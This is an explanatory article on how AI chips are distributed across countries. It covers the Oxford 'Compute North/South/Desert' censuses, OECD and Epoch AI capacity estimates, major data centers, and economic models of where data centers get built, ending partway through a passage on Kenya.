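# The global geography of AI compute: Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

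## How Oxford researchers mapped AI chips by country

AI compute is computing capacity suited to training or running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialized chips housed in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers. Each data center is subject to the laws of the country it stands in, and governments have come to treat the location of AI chips as a strategic matter. A team led from the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, made the first attempt at a world map of these chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the places where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips and sorted countries into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" host chips good enough to train AI models. Those in the "Compute South" host only older chips, better suited to running models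 that already exist. All other countries make up the "Compute Desert".

### Training, inference and the chips behind them

Training is the computation that produces a model from data. A developer runs a huge set of examples through the model, adjusting its internal numbers a little each time, until the outputs are good enough. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for users, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question.

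A training run takes so much computation that many chips have to share the work. Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, estimated that a single chip of the kind found in a high-end home computer would need about 288 years to train ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 chips at once to train it. Dividing 288 years by 10,000 gives ten or eleven days. Inference takes far less computation per task, but the consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2026) notes that the total can become large when many people use a model. Lehdonvirta thought that serving a popular model might take even more compute than training it.

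An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted to do many calculations in parallel, as both jobs require. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. The American company Nvidia leads the market. It launched its V100 in 2017, its A100 in 2020 and, according to the Oxford team, its H100 in 2023. Each was the company's best AI chip at the time. Nvidia's competitors include AMD, which also sells GPUs, and Google, which designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

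### Who runs the chips, and why the team looked at public clouds

Three kinds of organization provide AI compute on a large scale. Governments fund supercomputers, mostly for academic and military users, but few were designed for AI training. Companies build private clusters of linked GPU servers for their own work or to lease to another firm; Meta trained its early Llama models on one. Public cloud providers rent out computing on demand to any customer. Lehdonvirta and colleagues compare this use of "public" to the one in "public house"; it doesn't mean state-owned. The largest cloud companies are called hyperscalers.

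The team chose public clouds partly because Amazon, Microsoft and Google host a large share of the training of the most advanced models, often in partnership with AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and because university groups can rent the same kind of chips. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, treats the Oxford census as a pilot for its own statistics. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* gives similar reasons for focusing on public clouds and adds that they are easier to measure than private clusters or government facilities. Cloud companies have to tell customers what they sell and where, while owners of private clusters don't have to disclose this. However, the compute that is easiest to measure may not be typical of the rest.

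Cloud companies sell computing by region, a cluster of linked data centers in one area, and customers choose the region where their computation will run. For example, "us-central1" in Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* is a region near the geographic center of the United States. Each region is divided into one or more availability zones, each of which may contain several data centers. The chips available vary by region, and many regions have no AI chips. Anyone who can see what customers see can therefore check each region and record which chips are for rent there.

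### The census of October 2023

The Oxford team studied six hyperscalers: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud from the United States, and Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud from China. The researchers judged that these six had the great majority of the market, both worldwide and in each part of the world. They used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region as of October 2023, along with its country and whether it offered any of five Nvidia GPUs (the H100, A100, V100, H800 and A800). Nvidia had introduced the H800 and A800 to get around American limits on chip exports to China, and the US government soon extended the limits to cover them.

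The researchers recorded a yes or no for whether each region had each type of chip. They did not record how many chips a region had, how much memory came with them, or how large a cluster one customer could rent. If two companies each had a region near the same city, the researchers counted them as two regions. They counted Hong Kong separately from mainland China because its legal system is partly separate and the cloud companies list it separately.

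The Oxford team also interviewed ten people between October 2023 and April 2024 to check the method and collect possible explanations for the pattern. Five were researchers, three worked for hyperscalers and two worked in policy. The sample was small, and it was far from random because the team found the interviewees through its own professional networks.

The census found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. In 101 of those regions, spread over 30 countries, customers could rent at least one of the five GPUs. China had 27 of these GPU regions and the United States had 22, which left 52 for the other 28 countries. (By coincidence, the OECD also reports a figure of 101 from the same data, but for all cloud regions in its member countries, with or without GPUs.) The H100, then new, was available in nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. No region offered an H800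 or an A800.

China had more GPU regions than the United States, but their chips were generally older. Of the 22 American regions, 18 had A100s. Of the 27 Chinese regions, nine had A100s and 19 had V100s, so one must have had both and 18 had nothing better than the V100. No Chinese region offered the H100, which the United States bans from export to China. There may still have been H100s in China. TIME magazine, which covered the paper before its publication, pointed to press reports of a black market in smuggled chips, and one of the interviewees thought any such chips would probably end up in private clusters, where they attract less notice.

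### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

The researchers classify each country by the best chip available in any of its surveyed cloud regions. If that chip is an A100 or an H100, the country is in the Compute North, and if it is a V100, the country is in the Compute South. A country where none of the five GPUs is available to rent is in the Compute Desert, even if it has cloud regions.

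This rule is based on a judgment about what each chip can do. The OECD, which now sorts chips into tiers for its own data, draws the same line. It rates the A100 as capable of training, and the V100 as capable only of inference and fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose). The line depends on the date, though. The V100 was Nvidia's best AI chip until 2020, so a map drawn before then would have had to treat it as training hardware.

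India had nine cloud regions in the census. Three had GPUs, and one of those three had A100s, which puts India in the Compute North. Brazil had five regions. One offered V100s and the others had none of the listed chips, so Brazil is in the Compute South. The United Arab Emirates had three regions but none of the five GPUs, so it is in the Compute Desert, along with countries that have no cloud region at all. The table shows these and a few other cases.

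| Country | Cloud regions | With any of the five GPUs | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 | North |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 | North |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | North |
| India | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | North |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | South |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | South |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Desert |
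| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Desert |

Besides the United States and China, the North has 15 members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The South has 13: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand and Turkey. All other countries are in the Desert. Nine of them did have cloud regions: the Philippines and eight rich countries (Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Spain and the United Arab Emirates). South Africa was the only African country with a cloud region of any kind.

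Ten of the 15 countries in the Compute North qualified through a single region with A100 chips. India is one of them, and it would be in the Compute South with Brazil if one company had equipped that region with V100s instead.

The names "Compute North" and "Compute South" play on "Global North" and "Global South", the loose terms for the world's richer and poorer countries. Lehdonvirta told TIME that they are just an analogy, meant to draw attention to global divisions in compute. The analogy works fairly well. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Database* (2025) divides the world into advanced economies and "emerging and developing" ones. It classes 14 of the 15 Compute North countries as advanced, all except India, and 11 of the 13 Compute South countries as emerging or developing. The two exceptions in the Compute South are Switzerland, which the paper mentions,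 and Taiwan, which it does not.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that the Desert includes all of the world's lower-middle-income and lower-income countries, but India is an exception. They cite the IMF for the classification, though the IMF's two main groups include no such category. The World Bank does have a lower-middle-income group, based on national income per person. India entered it in 2007, as Goreja (2026) reports in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, and was still in it on the World Bank's list for fiscal year 2026. India is also not among the countries that moved up in July 2026, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026). So at the time of the census, the world's most populous country was both lower-middle-income and in the Compute North. None of the other 29 countries with GPU regions is in a low or lower-middle group on the fiscal 2026 list, so the claim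 holds if India is excluded.

The researchers also state that only the United States had more regions with A100s than with V100s, but their own table shows one A100 region and no V100 region in each of Israel, Italy and Sweden. The United States does stand out in scale, with 18 A100 regions against nine in China and at most three anywhere else. There are smaller errors in the regional totals. Latin America is listed with five GPU regions, but its country rows add up to six, and the European Union's total is higher than the sum of its members' rows. None of these errors moves a country from one group to another.

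### What the map leaves out

Under the census's rule, Finland is a "desert" with no AI compute, because its one cloud region offered none of the five GPUs. Yet the Finnish town of Kajaani has LUMI, a supercomputer of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which European governments jointly buy such machines. LUMI's GPU section has 2,978 nodes with four AMD GPUs each, or 11,912 in all. LUMI ranked fifth among the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2023, one month after the census, according to TOP500's *EuroHPC/CSC*. The method excludes LUMI both because it is a government facility and because its main GPUs come from AMD.

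Lehdonvirta and colleagues think LUMI may offer AI developers a serious alternative to commercial clouds, and they argue that it leaves the divide between North and South intact because it is in the EU. But this argument treats the EU as one unit, while the rule sorts countries. If EU membership could lift Finland out of the Desert, it would have to lift Belgium, Poland and Spain too. It seems better to accept that the three groups describe what a customer can rent from six companies in a given country. A country in the Desert can then still have a great many AI chips. Finland will soon have more, as EuroHPC JU (2026) announced on August 31 that it had signed the contract for LUMI's successor in Kajaani. AMD, which makes the chips, expects the new system to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity and to be deployed in the second half of 2027.

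Private clusters are missing from the map for the same reason, and some are far larger than LUMI. The researchers cite Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's claim in early 2024 that his company was investing in 340,000 H100s and A100s.

The authors left out Google's TPUs too, for what they call logistical reasons. This probably makes little difference to the grouping of countries. On Google Cloud's current list, 12 of the 17 zones with TPUs are in the United States, and the others are in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and Chile. The Netherlands and Japan are in the North anyway. Chile would move up from the South, because the zone in Santiago offers a recent TPU that the OECD rates as capable of training. Taiwan has only an early version, which the OECD does not rank. (Google's offer in October 2023 may well have looked different.)

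TPUs make up a large share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. It estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. All of Google's chips come to around 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world total, so TPUs alone would be about a fifth. Epoch AI sorts these chips by owner and includes those Google keeps for itself, so one cannot simply add its figures to a map of countries. If most TPUs are in the United States, as the list of zones suggests, a map without them understates the American lead.

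The census also left out some weaker chips. The five it counted did not include Nvidia's T4, which the OECD considers good enough for inference, or the A10, which the OECD puts in the same tier as the V100. A region with only T4s would therefore have counted as having no GPUs. Some of the nine Desert countries with cloud regions may have had chips on which a local company could run a modest model, but the census does not show whether they did.

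The largest gap in the data is the number of chips in each region. A region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands, so the regional totals, 27 for China and 22 for the United States, are a poor guide to which country has more compute. Cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten interviewees would or could give a figure. They said that quantities vary a lot between regions, and that some regions have too few GPUs to serve more than a handful of customers or to train a large model in a reasonable time. Most agreed that American regions probably have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, though Chinese regions might make up for weaker chips with larger numbers of V100s.

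Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude from this that chip counts, if they were available, would probably amplify the main pattern. That is plausible for the American lead, although it rests on the impressions of ten people. It helps less in the middle of the ranking, where ten countries from Australia to Sweden have one A100 region each and look identical on the map. Only estimates of capacity, which researchers have since begun to publish, can distinguish them.

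## Later counts, and how much compute each country holds

The same three researchers published a second census in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025). It used the same method as the first but surveyed nine companies instead of six. It added Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, which are small by world standards but of some importance in Europe. Together the nine companies have about 70% of the global market.

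### The 2025 census

The researchers found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, offered AI accelerators. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 24 of the countries had chips suited to training and nine had only chips suited to inference. Other press reports give 32 or 34 countries, but 24 and nine add up to 33. The United States had 26 of the accelerator regions, China 22 and the European Union 27, and the other 57 were elsewhere. Brazil was the only country in South America with an accelerator region, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

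The number of regions with AI chips rose from 101 in October 2023 to 132, and the number of countries with training chips rose from 17 to 24, but some of the rise may come from the wider survey. The second census added three companies and their regions, most of which are probably in Europe. It also apparently counted other vendors' chips, since ITPro describes Nvidia's as the majority, while the first census covered only five types of Nvidia GPU.

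Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a GPU region in 2023 but have none in the 2025 count, and China fell from 27 regions to 22. The reason is unclear, but old chips are probably part of it. In 2023, the three South American countries and 18 of China's 27 GPU regions had nothing better than the V100, which was eight years old by 2025. The cloud companies may have stopped renting it out, or the researchers may have stopped counting it. Brazil and South Africa also had only V100s in 2023 and are still in the count, so if the researchers stopped counting the V100, both countries must have acquired other chips by 2025.

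If the companies withdrew their chips, developers in Peru lost nearby compute, but if only the definition changed, they may have lost nothing. A fair comparison would need to cover the same companies and chips in both years, so for now it seems safer to treat the 2025 census as a separate snapshot. Chile may already count again as a country with AI compute because Google has TPUs in Santiago.

### The OECD's version of the count

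The OECD described its version of the method in a working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, and has since automated the data collection. Software now queries each cloud company's application programming interface (API), which customers' programs use to communicate with the cloud. It retrieves a list of availability zones, the machines for rent in each zone, and the GPU in each machine. The OECD therefore counts availability zones instead of regions.

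For now the data cover Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Exoscale and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The OECD plans to add Huawei. Until it does, any country where only Huawei rents out GPUs will appear to have none.

There are four chip tiers, and each zone gets the tier of its best chip. Zones without any GPU form a separate category.

| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
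| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; Google TPU v5p |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla P100 and M60 |

One of the resulting indicators is the share of a country's zones in each tier. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more compute. For example, a country whose only zone has A100s scores 100% in Tier 1, while a country with A100s in 25 of its 50 zones scores 50%, although the second country very probably has more compute.

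The country results that the OECD gives with the working paper still come from the 2023 pilot. Of the OECD's 38 members, 13 were in the Compute North, four in the Compute South (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey) and 21 in the Compute Desert.

### Whether a "training" chip can still train a current model

Tier 1 now ranges from the A100 of 2020 to the much newer B300, and a zone with either chip gets the same rating. A university group can still rent A100s to train a small model, but training one of today's leading models is much harder, mainly because of the scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year since 2010. At that rate, it grew more than a thousandfold in the five years after the A100 came out.

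The map also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. If the Oxford team had drawn the line at the H100 in October 2023, the Compute North would have shrunk from 17 countries to two, the United States and the Netherlands. That threshold would have been too strict at the time, because the H100 was new and developers were still training large models on A100s. The A100 threshold is now too lenient for the most advanced models. The 24 countries with training chips in the 2025 census are best understood as places where a customer can train some model. Whether anyone could train a leading model there depends on the number of chips, which neither the censuses nor the OECD data include.

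### Comparing regions with capacity

The United States' share differs greatly between the two kinds of measure. In the 2025 census it had 26 of the 132 accelerator regions, or about 20%. In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, it had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. China had 15%, and Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in supercomputing, had marginal shares.

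If both sources described the same machines, the 26 American regions would hold 75% of the compute and the 106 regions elsewhere 25%, so the average American region would have about 12 times as much as the average region elsewhere. This ratio is only an illustration, because the sources cover different things.

Unlike the census, Epoch AI's data include private clusters and weight each cluster by its performance. But the census fully counts modest groups of GPUs in cloud regions, which may be too small or too poorly documented for Epoch AI to list.

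Epoch AI can also list only publicly disclosed clusters. The website Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI's documentation, reports that the dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's GPU cluster performance. Secrecy probably affects China most. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The American share of 75% could therefore be too high, and the cluster data alone cannot show by how much.

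### Following the chips through customs

A newer estimate avoids part of this problem by using customs records, which capture imported chips even if their owners never announce a cluster. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips went. The group last updated its database of chip imports on November 12, 2026. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

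The table puts the three measures side by side, with rounded figures.

| Measure | United States | China | All other countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with accelerators, 2025 | 20% | 17% | 64% | ITPro |
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute received since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% | Epoch AI |

The two capacity measures come from the same group but use different evidence, and they roughly agree on the United States. The American lead is therefore unlikely to be just a result of better publicity. The drop from 75% to 72% doesn't show a decline, since the methods differ.

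The Chinese figure is less certain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute, which implies a Chinese total of around 2 million. Epoch AI also estimates that Google's chips amount to 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. If the two estimates refer to roughly the same date, China's share including smuggled chips is again about 10%. The low and high smuggling estimates would change that share to about 8% or 15%, which is still far below the United States' share.

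Smuggling can also distort the figures for countries that chips pass through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An estimate based on Malaysia's customs records alone would place those chips in Malaysia.

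All these shares can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold was sold within the past year. A country can therefore move up a long way by buying heavily for a year or two, but it soon falls behind if it stops buying.

### Individual sites: Horinger and Colossus 2

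Epoch AI also keeps a database of individual data centers, with estimates of their capacity. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They then examine permits, company disclosures and more images, and use models to estimate each site's power, compute and cost, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. In September 2026 the database had 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A more recent version has 99 sites.

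The five largest data centers by compute are all in the United States. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, first with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. A site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI is second with 1,019,000.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China and uses Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces its growth. The first building opened by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. A second was running by May 2026 and a third by August, which brought the total to 81,000. The evidence that a building has opened can be as slight as blurred fans on a cooling tower, which suggest the fans are turning, or cars parked in front. The estimate of the number of chips depends on company statements and on the reported share of server racks in use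 in the area, about 76%.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Horinger at roughly 7% of Colossus 2's compute. That fits an earlier version of Epoch AI's database, which listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. With the newer figure, the ratio is about 5.5%. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

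The gap in electric power is much smaller. The computing equipment at Horinger can draw 170 megawatts, about 14% as much as Colossus 2, so the American site gets around 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. Power capacity is easier to observe than chips, but ranking countries by data center power would overstate China's position in compute.

If China has around 2 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has only about 4% of them, so it is a poor guide to the country as a whole. Most of the rest must be in places that the database doesn't cover. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, an online chart of Epoch AI's data, notes that three of the 86 sites in the September version were Chinese and attributes this low number to the limits of open sources.

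The site data also show differences between countries that look alike in the census. Malaysia was one of 13 countries in the Compute South in 2023. In autumn 2026, DayOne Nusajaya, a data center in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, was for a time the fifth largest by power in Epoch AI's database. Its capacity of 473 megawatts was almost three times that of Horinger.

### Operating and announced capacity in the Gulf

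The Gulf states rank very differently depending on whether one counts running or announced data centers. The 2025 census found AI chips in Middle Eastern cloud regions, but Epoch AI's cluster data of May 2025 lists the very large sites in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as "Planned".

The biggest is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that it would have 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, about as many as the whole world has by the estimate above. The figure is based on the campus's stated power and expected completion date, and Epoch AI calls it very rough. The campus includes Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned 1-gigawatt cluster, so adding the two would count some of the capacity twice.

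Saudi Arabia's plans are at a similar stage. The Saudi company Humain has announced up to 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Another company, DataVolt, signed a $5 billion agreement for a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, the new city that Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2028. The $5 billion looks far too little for 1.5 gigawatts of working AI chips, since Epoch AI estimates the cost of Horinger, at 170 megawatts, at $6.4 billion.

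In April 2026, during the conflict with Iran, Epoch AI's Josh You wrote that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion.

Announcements are a poor basis for ranking other countries too. Epoch AI's list of planned sites includes a 1-gigawatt data center in India, another in France, and a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI marks as unlikely. Chinese plans are much harder to find, and the Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters through 2030 because they had too little information. A ranking by announced capacity would therefore tend to put the Gulf states too high relative to China.

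## Why AI data centers concentrate, and the case of Africa

Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford asked their ten interviewees why the best AI chips were concentrated in the United States. They drew three main explanations from the answers: export controls, the slow spread of new chips, and early American demand. Each has different implications for whether the gap will close.

### Export controls, slow diffusion and early demand

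Export controls help explain why China's chips were generally older. Chinese cloud companies could import A100s only until the controls took effect and could not import H100s at all, while the V100 is exempt. If the controls were the only cause, China would lag until they ended or until Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers caught up.

But Brazil and Switzerland also had nothing better than V100s in 2023, though no American ban applied to them. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examined what Brazil and Mexico would need to train their own models. Every configuration it considered used far fewer than 50,000 GPUs, a cap discussed in debates about export rules. The tighter limits were the cost of the hardware and, for larger clusters, the national grids.

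A simpler explanation is that new chips spread slowly. Nvidia is an American company with its strongest distribution networks at home, so new chips may reach American data centers before those in other countries. If so, the gap should shrink with time. The number of countries with training chips rose from 17 to 24 between the two censuses, which fits this explanation, although the second census surveyed more companies.

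When the total supply of compute is growing fast, a constant delay in buying it can sustain a gap between countries. Sales of computing power are growing about 2.5-fold per year, so a country that copied every American purchase one year late would have only 40% as much compute as the United States. With a two-year delay, it would have 16%.

The last explanation is what Lehdonvirta and colleagues call path dependence. The first large group of companies and researchers training big models was in the United States, so cloud companies put their strongest chips there. Few customers do advanced AI development, and one interviewee reasoned that "you want a few super units" instead of copies everywhere. When developers in other countries began training models, they could usually rent chips in the United States without much loss of performance. Their demand then helped pay for more chips there. If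 this explanation is right, the concentration will last, as it has in many other industries.

The later evidence seems to fit this explanation best. Training chips have reached more countries, yet the United States still received 72% of the compute sold since 2022. Exceptions include Japan, France and the United Kingdom, which in 2023 each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s. All three have a lot of local AI development, and legal or political obstacles may keep some of their developers from sending data to the United States.

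### Why training can be far away

A developer can send training data to a distant data center once, wait for the run to finish and download the model. Moving the data takes little energy, about 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), which models where to build data centers across 149 countries. At that rate, sending ten terabytes takes 600 kilowatt-hours, which a 100-megawatt data center uses in about 22 seconds. The study proposes building data centers where energy is abundant and sending them work through fiber-optic cables.

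Every inference request sends data to a server and back. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a server 6,000 kilometers away adds at least 60 milliseconds to each round trip. A user waiting several seconds for a written answer won't notice the delay, but it can spoil a conversation with a voice assistant. The cost of transferring data also adds up. The interviewees thought this was why the older V100s, still adequate for inference, were spread more evenly around the world than the A100s.

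Companies used to spread data centers out to be near their users. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that new AI sites cluster instead. North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific have more than 90% of the projected capacity. The forecast covers six American companies, so it leaves out Chinese and Gulf developers.

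Clustering also strains power systems. Chen and colleagues project that in 2030 the ratio of data centers' electricity demand to a region's generating capacity will be almost 0.5 in Ireland but below 0.1 in Texas. Crowded grids could push some construction elsewhere, and countries with cheap, plentiful power might be able to host it.

### The World Bank model: why cheap power is not enough

In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), World Bank economist Michael Lokshin builds a trade model that covers 85 countries and treats computation as an export like any other.

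The model first estimates the cost of producing a unit of compute, such as an hour on one GPU, in each country, based on the costs of electricity, hardware and the data center. Lokshin corrects for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost, and its price is much the same everywhere, so national differences come almost entirely from the other 10%.

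Lokshin finds that production costs differ by just 12–20% between countries. Suppose the cheapest country produces a unit for $100, with $90 going to hardware and $10 to everything else. In a country where hardware costs the same but everything else costs three times as much, the total is only $120.

The model then adds the costs of selling abroad. Training can be done anywhere, but inference loses some value with distance. Buyers also count a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost of relying on a country they don't trust. The premium depends on the buyer and the seller, so the same data center can be competitive for one customer and too expensive for another. Each country's capacity limits how much it can sell.

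Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model. Suppose it can produce a unit for $100 and a buyer in a rich country would pay $112 at home. A sovereignty premium of 12% would then cancel Kyrgyzstan's cost advantage.

Higher financing costs can also outweigh savings on electricity. Lokshin calculates that an operator whose cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than that of a large Western cloud company pays about $0.29 more per GPU-hour. This is plausible, since ten percent of the price of a $25,000 chip is $2,500 a year, or about 29 cents per hour. That extra cost is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers, so the electricity difference must be about 7 cents per GPU-hour. A Kyrgyz operator that saved the full 7 cents on electricity but faced this financing gap would still pay about 22 cents more per GPU-hour.

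Kyrgyzstan has 5 megawatts of data center capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centers. The developing countries that attract the most investment, Malaysia, India and Brazil, rank in the middle on cost.

Lokshin concludes that the main obstacle to exports is a lack of credible institutions, including enforceable data rules, stable regulation and power contracts that investors can rely on. In his model, distrust among buyers in OECD countries eliminates nearly all the exports that developing countries could otherwise make.

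That last result is less certain than the narrow range of costs, because trust is hard to quantify. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows that some other inputs also involve judgment, such as the grid reliability index, which includes scores he assigned himself. Some cases also count against the result about trust. Armenia, which is not a large or established market, is deploying 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment.

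### The Carnegie model: why speed matters

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a different model in June 2026. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries, none of them African. In the United States, it would be worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

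| Change | Loss of value, $ million |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | 877 |
| Delay of one year | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Delay of six months | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Hot instead of cool climate | 60 |

A one-year delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price. Most of this loss comes from discounting, since money that arrives later is worth less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a discount rate of about 6% per year. Pushing the same income back by one year at that rate reduces its value by 5.7%, close to the 5.4% in the table. (The model counts in whole years, which is partly why the loss from a one-year delay isn't twice the loss from six months.)

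The time from a data center project's approval to its first operation ranges from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany. In the United States it is 24 months. Grid connections cause much of the delay. In the Netherlands, a new data center can wait up to ten years for one. Many American developers generate their own electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, until the grid connection is ready. This costs more per kilowatt-hour but can save a year or more.

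The ranking of countries is sensitive to these times. The United Arab Emirates comes first and the United States second, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth. A prolonged war in the Gulf that caused a one-year delay and raised insurance and construction costs would drop the Emirates to sixth.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the continental United States. It values the GPU-hours lost before a site opens at their market rental price, because the same chips could earn money elsewhere. This suggests that a delay may hurt the host country more than the company, because the company can send its chips to another site and the country may then lose the data center altogether.

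### How the two models fit together

Both models imply that cheap electricity is a weak basis for a national strategy, because most of the money goes into chips that cost about the same everywhere. They differ on which factor matters most because they hold different factors constant.

Carnegie assumes that the data center belongs to a large technology company that pays for it from its own cash flow. The cost of capital and revenue are the same in every country, and the data center runs at 70% of capacity. These assumptions exclude most of the financing and trust problems that Lokshin considers decisive. His model compares the cost per unit of compute, and he does not emphasize construction delays.

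So Carnegie's model is probably better for predicting where Microsoft or Google will build next, while Lokshin's is probably better for predicting whether a local company in a poorer country can compete for foreign customers. For such a company, high capital costs and delays also make each other worse. If its discount rate were 16% instead of 6%, a one-year delay would remove about 14% of a project's value instead of 5.7%.

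### Africa's barriers

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but only 0.6% of global data center capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). The figure covers data centers of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide to AI compute.

Data center investors look for reliable electricity, strong fiber networks, international connections, land and permits, finance and predictable regulation, according to *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026) by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. IFC also reports growing investment in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco, despite persistent problems with power and connectivity.

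Weak demand may be just as serious a problem. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that an expensive GPU cluster has to be busy most of the time to earn a reasonable return. If a cluster runs at 35% of capacity instead of the 70% assumed in Carnegie's model, each hour sold has to cover almost twice the cost, because the owner pays for the chips whether or not anyone uses them. African developers who can train models abroad have little reason to pay more for a local cluster, unless they need fast responses or have to keep their data in the country.

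African buyers also depend on very few suppliers. Nvidia had 92% of the market for data center GPUs in 2023, according to the World Bank. A company that wants a few thousand chips has little bargaining power with a supplier whose largest customers order hundreds of thousands.

### Kenya's suspended flagship

The sponsors of Kenya's largest AI project could have overcome several of these barriers. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced the project in 2024. *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that G42 and its partners were to lead an investment of more than $1 billion in a geothermal-powered data center at Olkaria. The data center would have supported a new Microsoft cloud region for East Africa. The developers planned to start with 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1 gigawatt.

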